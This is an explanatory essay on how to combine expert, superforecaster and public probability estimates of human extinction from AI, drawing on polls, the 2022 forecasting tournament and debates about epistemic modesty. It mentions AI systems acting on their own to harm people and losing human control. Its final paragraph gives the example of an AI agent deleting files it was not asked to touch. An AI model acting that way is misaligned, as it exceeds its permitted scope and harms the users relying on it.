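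So the public isn't simply more afraid of AI. People who expect weak AI can still expect it to take jobs, spread lies or make people worse at thinking. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans do worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and want companies to slow development but not stop it.

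Politics has affected the trend. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's later *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the figures at 61% and 44%. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so at least one has been responding to something besides the evidence. Including the public's view in an average would therefore partly include the country's political divisions.

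Lay views can also change within an hour. The audience at the Harvard event on AI risk heard a short talk by Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, and then a longer discussion that included counterarguments. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, reports that 9 of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

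The newcomers' higher estimates after the talk mostly reflected Soares's opinion rather than their own independent judgment, though it can be reasonable to change your mind after hearing new arguments. The national polls may also reflect other people's opinions, since they were taken after widely reported warnings from the heads of AI companies.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known comparison of experts and superforecasters is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Shortly before the release of ChatGPT, its 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 soon enough to reward its accuracy, so the organisers rewarded participants for accurately predicting one another's long-range forecasts and for writing persuasive explanations.

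The table shows each group's median estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |

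The AI experts' median estimate for extinction was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters'. But few AI experts took part, so the interval around their median is wide and slightly overlaps the superforecasters' interval. The two groups were proportionally somewhat closer on catastrophe, where AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and superforecasters gave 2.13%.

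Months of discussion barely changed these views. On the equal weight view, participants who regarded one another as peers should have moved closer together, so either they didn't see one another as peers or they didn't follow the rule. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where no outcome would soon show they were wrong. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

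The overestimates are good evidence that worried participants misjudged other people's opinions. The extreme long-range forecasts are harder to interpret, because an unbiased person who thinks that only much more advanced AI could kill everyone would also give low numbers for 2030 and high ones for 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in April and May 2023 between 11 people sceptical of the danger and 11 concerned about it. Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

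Misunderstanding did not fully explain the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but found none that would close more than a small part of the gap. They disagreed mainly about what would happen after that, how fast the world can change, and which side has the burden of proof. The estimates also depended on the exact outcome. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, about eight times the sceptics' estimate for an existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median for the same question was 32%.

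### Who counts as an expert on AI catastrophe?

An estimate of catastrophic risk from AI depends on how capable AI will become, whether people will be able to control it, how governments will react, and how hard it is to kill a large part of humanity. No profession covers all of these questions. Machine learning researchers know most about building the systems, and safety researchers have thought most about losing control of them. Neither group has special training in war, epidemics or government.

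*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises policymakers for deferring to "AI experts" as though they were one profession with one opinion. Its main example is the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The United Nations Secretary-General responded within two weeks as if the signatories spoke for the field, although computer scientists, technology executives and think tank researchers were deeply divided.

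Estimates have varied between types of expert for more than a decade. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked four groups how likely human-level AI was to lead to an existential catastrophe in the long run. The estimates were 18% and 24% for participants at two conferences, on the theory of AI and on general AI respectively, but only 6% for members of a Greek AI association and 8% for highly cited AI researchers. The conference participants had probably thought more about the question, but they may also have chosen their subject because they already expected AI to be powerful and dangerous.

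Similar differences persist. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause. The 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% for extremely bad long-run outcomes from AI. Only 10.3% of those researchers had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, and those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. This may be because studying the problem reveals the danger, or because worried people are more likely to study it.

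The researchers shared the public's worry about AI to some degree but thought poorly of many people's reasons for it. A majority gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. But 55% said that people's concerns about future AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, compared forecasts from academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. Although economists and company staff have different knowledge, the median member of every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 and annual growth of 2.5% in the US economy. The choice of experts hardly affects that forecast, but it changes the estimate of extinction risk by a factor of several.

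#### Who gets into the sample

In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of its members have long regarded AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. People who attend its events have heard the arguments for that view more often than other AI researchers have. If these attendees learned the view from the same few writers, their judgments are not independent.

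Recruitment for the adversarial collaboration was even more selective, because the project was meant to bring together people who disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded it, and other members of the effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. We can therefore learn a good deal from the results about why these two groups disagree, but very little about what a typical AI researcher believes.

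The survey of 2,778 researchers had a broader sample, though only 15% of those contacted took part. Open Philanthropy also helped fund it. The survey's organizers paid participants, revealed little about the subject in advance, and looked for signs that worried people were more likely to respond. They found no bias large enough to change the results much.

A moderate bias in who responded would not change the main conclusion. In the survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. If such people were one and a half times as likely as their colleagues to take part, the true share among all the researchers contacted would be about 29%, which is noticeably lower but still a large minority of the field.

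*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists wording and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys. The tournament gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. Anyone who was unsure could easily have stayed close to that number. Repeated surveys of the same people don't remove this problem, but they can show who changes their mind when the evidence changes.

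#### Money and reputation

In the disputes over tobacco and lead, companies had a financial reason to reassure the public, so readers knew which claims to discount. With AI, commercial interests can push estimates in either direction. A company that fears regulation has a reason to play down the danger. But warning that AI might destroy humanity makes its product sound powerful, and strict rules could keep out smaller competitors. Safety researchers may also find it easier to raise money when people are frightened.

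In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction were sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

How much a company's warning should count depends on how likely the company would be to give it if AI were safe. Suppose leaders would warn of extinction 60% of the time if the danger were serious and 50% of the time if it were not, because warnings are good publicity. A warning would then multiply the odds of serious danger by only 1.2. If warnings drove away customers, leaders might give them 30% of the time if the danger were serious and 5% if it were not, and a warning would multiply the odds by 6. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Relying on experts with little to gain or lose from either answer is safer, but they are hard to find because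 companies employ or fund so many researchers in the field.

### Whose forecasts have been accurate?

Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100, but 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had known answers by September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the results for experts and superforecasters. The speed of AI progress surprised both groups, especially the superforecasters. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened.

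| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four results have largely the same cause, which is that language models improved much faster than most people expected. If they amount to a single test, the odds are roughly 3 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. If they count as four separate tests, multiplying the ratios between the two columns gives odds of about 65 to 1.

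The experts may also have forecast AI better partly because they expect technology in general to advance quickly, and not only because they know about AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were more so. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

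Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A separate sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. This is the most direct evidence available on laypeople's accuracy on these subjects, and it counts strongly against giving them the same weight as experts or superforecasters.

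Individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than simple formulas that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend.

Forecasts from spring 2026 look cautious too. The panel's eighth survey asked for the length of the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert needs to do them. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours, the median expert 3.4 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic.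 AI had already passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. But the three forecasts were so close together that the result is weak evidence about which group forecasts better.

Company leaders have an advantage on such questions because they see unreleased models and know what they plan to build and sell. They have no similar inside knowledge of how governments would respond to a dangerous AI system.

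The superforecasters have since changed their views more than the experts. Panel members rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. Among those who answered both times, superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 points, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. Superforecasters now expect the eight-hour software milestone sooner than experts do and think a major harm event is more likely. Their 2022 extinction estimate of 0.38% is therefore a poor guide to what they would say today.

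### Why being right about progress isn't enough

People who correctly predict the speed of AI progress can still misjudge its danger, but the speed affects the size of the risk. The panel's experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. If a reader accepts those estimates, considers only those two scenarios for simplicity, and thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, the overall risk is 3.6%. If the experts' better record on AI persuades the reader that rapid progress is 60% likely, the risk rises to 6.8%.

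That is nearly double, but the change is small compared with the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group, whose estimates of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. Most of that gap must come from different views of what powerful AI would do. The tournament's superforecasters gave similar evidence in a follow-up question. When they assumed that human-level or economically transformative AI would arrive by 2070, they raised their estimate of extinction from AI from 0.225% to 1%, still below the AI experts' 3%.

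Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found the same pattern in economic forecasts. Experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they had different views of what highly capable systems would do, and much less because they expected different rates of progress. Knowing who predicted test scores accurately doesn't settle that kind of disagreement.

In the tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. If the accurate forecasters had mostly given high estimates, or mostly low ones, that would have been a reason to trust those estimates. A modest link could have gone unnoticed, because there were only 38 short-run questions and only a few were about AI. But for now, knowing who did best on those questions doesn't help identify the right estimate of extinction risk.

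A few years without a catastrophe won't do much to show who is right either. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% and another puts it at 0.08%. The first then gives a 99% chance of no catastrophe and the second gives 99.92%, so if 2030 passes without one, the result favours the second person's view by less than 1%. A forecaster who always predicts that there will be no catastrophe will have an excellent record until one happens.

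Smaller harms could be more informative. If AI causes an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, that will favour the experts' forecast of 62% over the public's 35% by about 1.8 to 1. How governments respond may be better evidence about catastrophe, because it would test the disagreement over whether a warning leads them to act.

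## How should the groups be weighted for catastrophic AI risk?

Past accuracy isn't enough to choose between the groups' estimates of extinction risk from AI, so a reader who wants a single probability has to weight them on other grounds. The figures from the 2022 tournament show how much that probability depends on the weights. Because the figures are historical, the results below illustrate a method and are not current estimates.

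### An example with the 2022 figures

The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the college graduates who stood in for the public gave 2%. The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of the odds are both about 2.5%. When the graduates answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events, their median was 1 in 30 million. Combining that with the experts' 3% gives an arithmetic mean of 1.5% and a geometric mean of about 0.003%, or 1 in 31,000.

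Giving the public less weight has very different effects in the two cases:

| Weight on the public | Public says 2%, either average | Public says 1 in 30 million, arithmetic | Public says 1 in 30 million, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.003% |
| 25% | 2.7–2.8% | 2.3% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 0.78% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.6% |

The public's weight hardly matters if its estimate is 2%. But if its estimate is 1 in 30 million, weighting the public at 1% gives a geometric mean about 800 times as large as weighting it at 50%.

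The correlation between the groups' errors matters in the same way. Suppose the public's typical error in log-odds is twice the experts'. The best weight on the public is then 20% if the errors are independent, 11% if their correlation is 0.3, and zero if it is 0.5. With the public's answer of 1 in 30 million, these weights give geometric means of 0.2%, 0.7% and 3%. With its answer of 2%, the result stays between 2.8% and 3%.

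But independent errors of those sizes would rarely produce such a wide gap unless the experts were very inaccurate too. The experts' odds are more than 900,000 times the public's. For a gap that wide to be typical, the experts would typically have to be wrong by a factor of nearly 500, and their 3% estimate would then be very weak evidence of the risk.

It is more likely that the graduates had no settled estimate. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described a follow-up in which the institute removed the rarest of its examples and several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction from AI was very unlikely. The graduates' original 2% came from the same pool of people, so it shouldn't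 raise anyone's confidence in the experts' 3%, even though the two figures are close.

### AI experts or superforecasters?

Without the public's figure, the reader still has to choose between the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. The AI experts deserve more weight if the field is changing so fast that only people at its forefront can keep up. Their better forecasts of AI test scores support this argument.

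However, AI researchers may be the wrong experts to ask about extinction. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) gives the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether bombs many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones would soon be built. Specialists in explosives would have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. The physicists were the right people to ask, even though the question seemed to be about explosives. Similarly, machine learning researchers may be the right people to ask what AI will be able to do, but not how governments will react to it.

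Some experts in the tournament also repeated other people's estimates. Karger recalls exchanges in which an expert cited a book by the philosopher Toby Ord as the basis for a forecast, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence.

Superforecasters have a record of careful probability judgments on other subjects. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't rely on anyone's estimate of this risk. If the two had to choose, though, they would trust superforecasters over AI experts, and they cite earlier research where trained forecasters outperformed specialists. The tournament's later results don't support that preference, since the two groups did equally well overall and the experts did better on AI.

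Superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within a few years at most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the best AI systems forecast about as accurately as superforecasters on its benchmark. If accuracy on such questions were enough to justify deferring to superforecasters about extinction, it would also justify deferring to those systems. The systems could count as another group in the average, but their errors probably wouldn't be independent of people's errors, because they learned from text that people wrote.

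Karger declines to say which group he trusts more. He also resists the midpoint, because the truth may lie outside the range between the two groups' estimates. Nobody has good evidence that people can tell a risk of one in a million from a risk of 1%. Selection may also have narrowed the gap between the groups. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy to spend 50 hours on a tournament, and three superforecasters told Karger they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the dangers. If many people stayed out for these reasons, the experts who took part were less worried than their colleagues, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than theirs, and the real gap is wider than the one the tournament measured.

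He advises working through a decision twice, once with each group's number. If both numbers lead to the same decision, the reader doesn't need to choose between them. If they don't, the reader should be less confident in the decision.

### Other ways to set the weights

Giving each group equal weight protects a reader who can't tell which group is better. Equal weights on the AI experts and the superforecasters give 1.7% with the arithmetic mean and 1.1% with the geometric mean. But the result depends on how the forecasters are grouped. The tournament also had general experts on existential risk, who gave 4.75%, and experts on nuclear and biological risks, who gave 2%. Weighting all four groups equally raises the results to 2.5% and 1.8%. Expert opinion then gets three quarters of the weight only because the organisers divided the experts into three groups.

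Accuracy would be a better basis for weights if it were measured on the right skill. On the 38 questions with known answers, accuracy supports roughly equal weights for experts and superforecasters and little or none for the public. The four AI results alone favour the experts' view by odds of 3 to 1, if they count as a single test. Treating that as a 75% chance that the experts have the better picture of AI gives an arithmetic average of 2.3%. If the results count as four separate tests, the average is close to 3%.

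But these weights are based on how well people predicted the speed of AI progress. More evidence will come in 2030, when the tournament's next questions can be answered. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. This question is also about progress, so its answer won't settle the disagreement over danger either.

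#### Different groups for different questions

A reader could instead ask each group only about what it knows. AI researchers would estimate how capable AI will become, economists how quickly businesses will use it, and people who study governments and disasters how society will respond. Lewis similarly suggests that the reader work out how the parts of a problem fit together but take the estimate for each part from the relevant specialists. In his example, astronomers and early rocket scientists agreed on how much acceleration space travel would need, but only the rocket scientists knew whether anyone could produce it. A reader who deferred to astronomers on the whole question would have wrongly concluded that space travel was impossible.

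Splitting up the question also shows where people disagree. In the institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, both sides expected AI to surpass human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%, according to Karger's figures as reported by Rodriguez and Harris. The two sides were also fairly close on the chance that, within the next 1,000 years, AI would cause either extinction or the loss of at least half the human population along with a large drop in wellbeing. The sceptics put it at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of their disagreement about 2100 therefore seems to be about how soon AI could do such harm.

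In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The two groups disagree about growth roughly as much as they do about extinction, and economists could help settle the growth question.

The weakness of this approach is that errors in the separate estimates multiply. Suppose specialists put the chance of very powerful AI at 90%, the chance that people then lose control of it at 20%, the chance that governments fail to contain it at 20%, and the chance that it then kills everyone at 10%. Multiplying these invented figures gives 0.36%. Doubling each of the last three gives 2.9%. Three fairly ordinary disagreements could account for nearly all of the gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Specialists also have to estimate each step assuming that the earlier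 ones have happened, since, for example, a government that let a company lose control of an AI system is probably worse than average at containing one.

#### Giving a range

Reporting a range of 0.38% to 3% avoids the need to choose weights and shows a decision-maker how much is in dispute. But both ends are medians, so the range leaves out most of the disagreement. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. A reader who reports a range should therefore explain whether it covers the groups' medians, their members' answers or the probabilities the reader finds plausible.

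### How far should a reader defer?

All of these schemes use other people's estimates, but readers who have studied the arguments about AI may want to include their own judgment too. Lewis, who worked on catastrophic biological risks when he wrote his essay, thinks it should count for almost nothing. He would give a reader's own conviction no more weight than that of one other person who is equally likely to be right. He compares a layperson to a sundial and a specialist to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, the sundial adds practically no information about the time, so splitting the difference properly means adopting the clock's reading.

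Lewis also asks critics who dismiss a group of experts as biased how they are better themselves. AI researchers may overrate the power of their own technology, but an amateur who follows AI closely may do the same while knowing less. Even if the critic is better than those researchers, some other group may be better still.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, takes the opposite side in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about when people should think they can do something unusually well. Yudkowsky objects to modesty in general, not just Lewis's version, mainly because modest people ignore evidence about themselves. Dreamers often believe they are awake, so if your only evidence were your belief that you are awake, you might have to put the chance that you are asleep at about a third. But you have far more evidence, and it would be absurd to ignore it because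 a dreamer might claim to have it too. Similarly, Yudkowsky argues, someone who has learned to avoid common errors of reasoning should take that into account, even though cranks also think they reason well.

In the online discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis reduced the dispute to two claims that Yudkowsky's side needs: that experts do so badly on many subjects that a careful outsider could do better, and that outsiders can reliably tell which subjects these are. Lewis thought the record of Yudkowsky's circle counted against them, apart from one big success in recognising the importance of AI. Another participant thought their record was very strong.

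That success is relevant here, but it doesn't show that the same people can tell a 3% risk from a 30% one. Yudkowsky's argument helps readers who have evidence of their own skill, such as a good record of forecasting AI. A reader without such evidence has little reason to move away from the experts' estimate, so Yudkowsky's and Lewis's views lead that reader to much the same estimate.

Deciding which experts to follow is harder. Lewis admits that choosing them can require the same judgment about the subject that modesty was supposed to replace. He notes that most philosophers are atheists but most philosophers of religion are theists, and he discounts the specialists' view because believers are more likely to enter that field. There is a similar reason to discount the views of AI safety researchers, but discounting them completely would mean ignoring the people who have thought most about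 the question.

Lewis suggests checking whether one group changes its mind after talking to the other. In the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk fell from 6% to 3% after discussion, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This is weak evidence in the superforecasters' favor, and Karger warns against giving it much weight because news at the time might explain the change. Since then, superforecasters have raised their ratings of AI's importance more than experts have, which is weak evidence in the experts' favor. The check might give a clearer result if forecasters recorded which argument or event changed their minds.

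### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think weighting the groups' estimates is a mistake when the purpose is public policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does with accidents. The second is to use theory, as an astronomer does when combining physics with data on thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a large one. The third is to point to a good record on similar questions. Extinction from AI has no close precedent and no reliable theory, and they argue that success at forecasting elections or wars doesn't carry over to it.

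They add that a forecaster's record would not reveal even large errors about small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two would have to answer around a hundred million questions before their logarithmic scores reliably showed which was better. With Brier scores, it would take about a trillion.

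Those enormous numbers come partly from the example's setup, in which only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1% and the forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough with logarithmic scoring. Researchers can write such questions. Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov is leading an experiment on small probabilities, and Karger gives examples with roughly known answers, such as the chance of dying from lightning or a falling fridge. These tests could identify people and response formats that handle small numbers well. But someone who passes them could still be badly wrong about AI, because there are good statistics on lightning deaths and none on extinction.

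Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, especially if the restriction mainly burdens one group, such as people who benefit from openly available AI models. A panel's estimate of 3% isn't much of a reason if nobody on the panel can explain it. They want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

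One reader replied under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. This seems right, because a government that decides against restrictions is relying on a judgment that the risk is low enough, even if it never writes down a number. Karger makes the related point that people in policy debates already rely on unstated forecasts, and that stating them lets others see where they disagree.

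Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus also replied to Narayanan and Kapoor. Her *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) argues that numerical forecasts make people accountable because others can track who predicts AI progress well. That is a good reason to collect forecasts of progress, but it doesn't help much with extinction, because no one could score the forecasts if it happened. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects.

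Their criticism is strongest against a policy that makes sense at 1% but not at 0.1%, because the evidence can't distinguish between those figures. A wide range can still be useful for a policy that makes sense at both.

### A procedure for combining the estimates

A reader who needs a number can work through five steps, here with the 2022 figures.

1. Make sure that the groups are answering the same question, including what they assume people will do about the danger. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the risk from asteroids is lower if people would deflect one, but that this doesn't make deflection unnecessary. In the same way, an estimate of AI risk that assumes strong safeguards can't show that nobody needs them. Ask in more than one format too. The public's estimate drops out at this step. The experts' and superforecasters' estimates stay in provisionally,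 because nobody has tested them this way.

2. Find out what each group knows that the other doesn't. Lewis recommends asking people for the credence they would have on their own assessment of the evidence, before they allow for other people's views. Suppose Adam's is 80% and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 40%. The average is 53%. If Beatrice first averages hers with Adam's and reports 60%, the average of the three reports rises to 60%, because Adam's opinion now counts one and a half times. The tournament's private first answers, 6% and 0.5%, have a geometric mean of 1.8%. The final answers, 3% and 0.38%, have one of 1.1%. The first answers are more independent, but the final ones draw on more information.

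3. Allow for interests and selection, and state the size of the correction. If a reader thinks that recruitment doubled the experts' odds, their 3% becomes 1.5%, and the geometric mean with the superforecasters' 0.38% falls to about 0.8%. Since the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, the reader should also calculate the result without this correction.

4. Choose the average that fits the disagreement. If one group probably has the right picture of AI and the other doesn't, use the arithmetic mean, with the probability that each group is right as its weight. If both are making noisy estimates from much the same information, use the geometric mean of the odds.

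5. Report how the result changes with each of these choices. On the 2022 figures, a reader could give about 1% as a central estimate and add that relying on either group alone would give 0.4% or 3%.

Karger notes that how large the disagreement is depends on how the number is used. A 3% risk implies about eight times as much expected damage as a 0.38% risk. But for someone who only wants to keep the risk below 5%, both figures are already low enough.

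### What the public can contribute

The public can help decide how much risk is acceptable, even if its own probability estimate gets no weight. Suppose a legislature decides, after public debate, that companies may not impose more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction this century for the sake of faster economic growth. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both above that limit, so a regulator could act without deciding which group is right. If the limit were 1 in 100, only the experts' estimate would exceed it, and the regulator would have to choose between them.

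People also differ in what they would want in return for accepting a risk. Someone with an incurable illness may accept more danger for faster medical research than a healthy person would, and someone who expects to lose a job to AI may accept less. Forecasting skill doesn't qualify anyone to settle these differences for everyone else. Karger suggests that groups that disagree greatly about the probability of catastrophe may still agree on policies, such as making AI companies liable for harm, so it is worth asking about those directly.

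People who use AI at work can also supply evidence about the risk. An office worker may see an AI agent delete files it wasn't asked to touch, or watch colleagues approve its work without reading it. Specialists could use reports of such incidents, along with data on how often people used the systems without trouble, to estimate how well human supervision works in practice and revise that part of their forecast.
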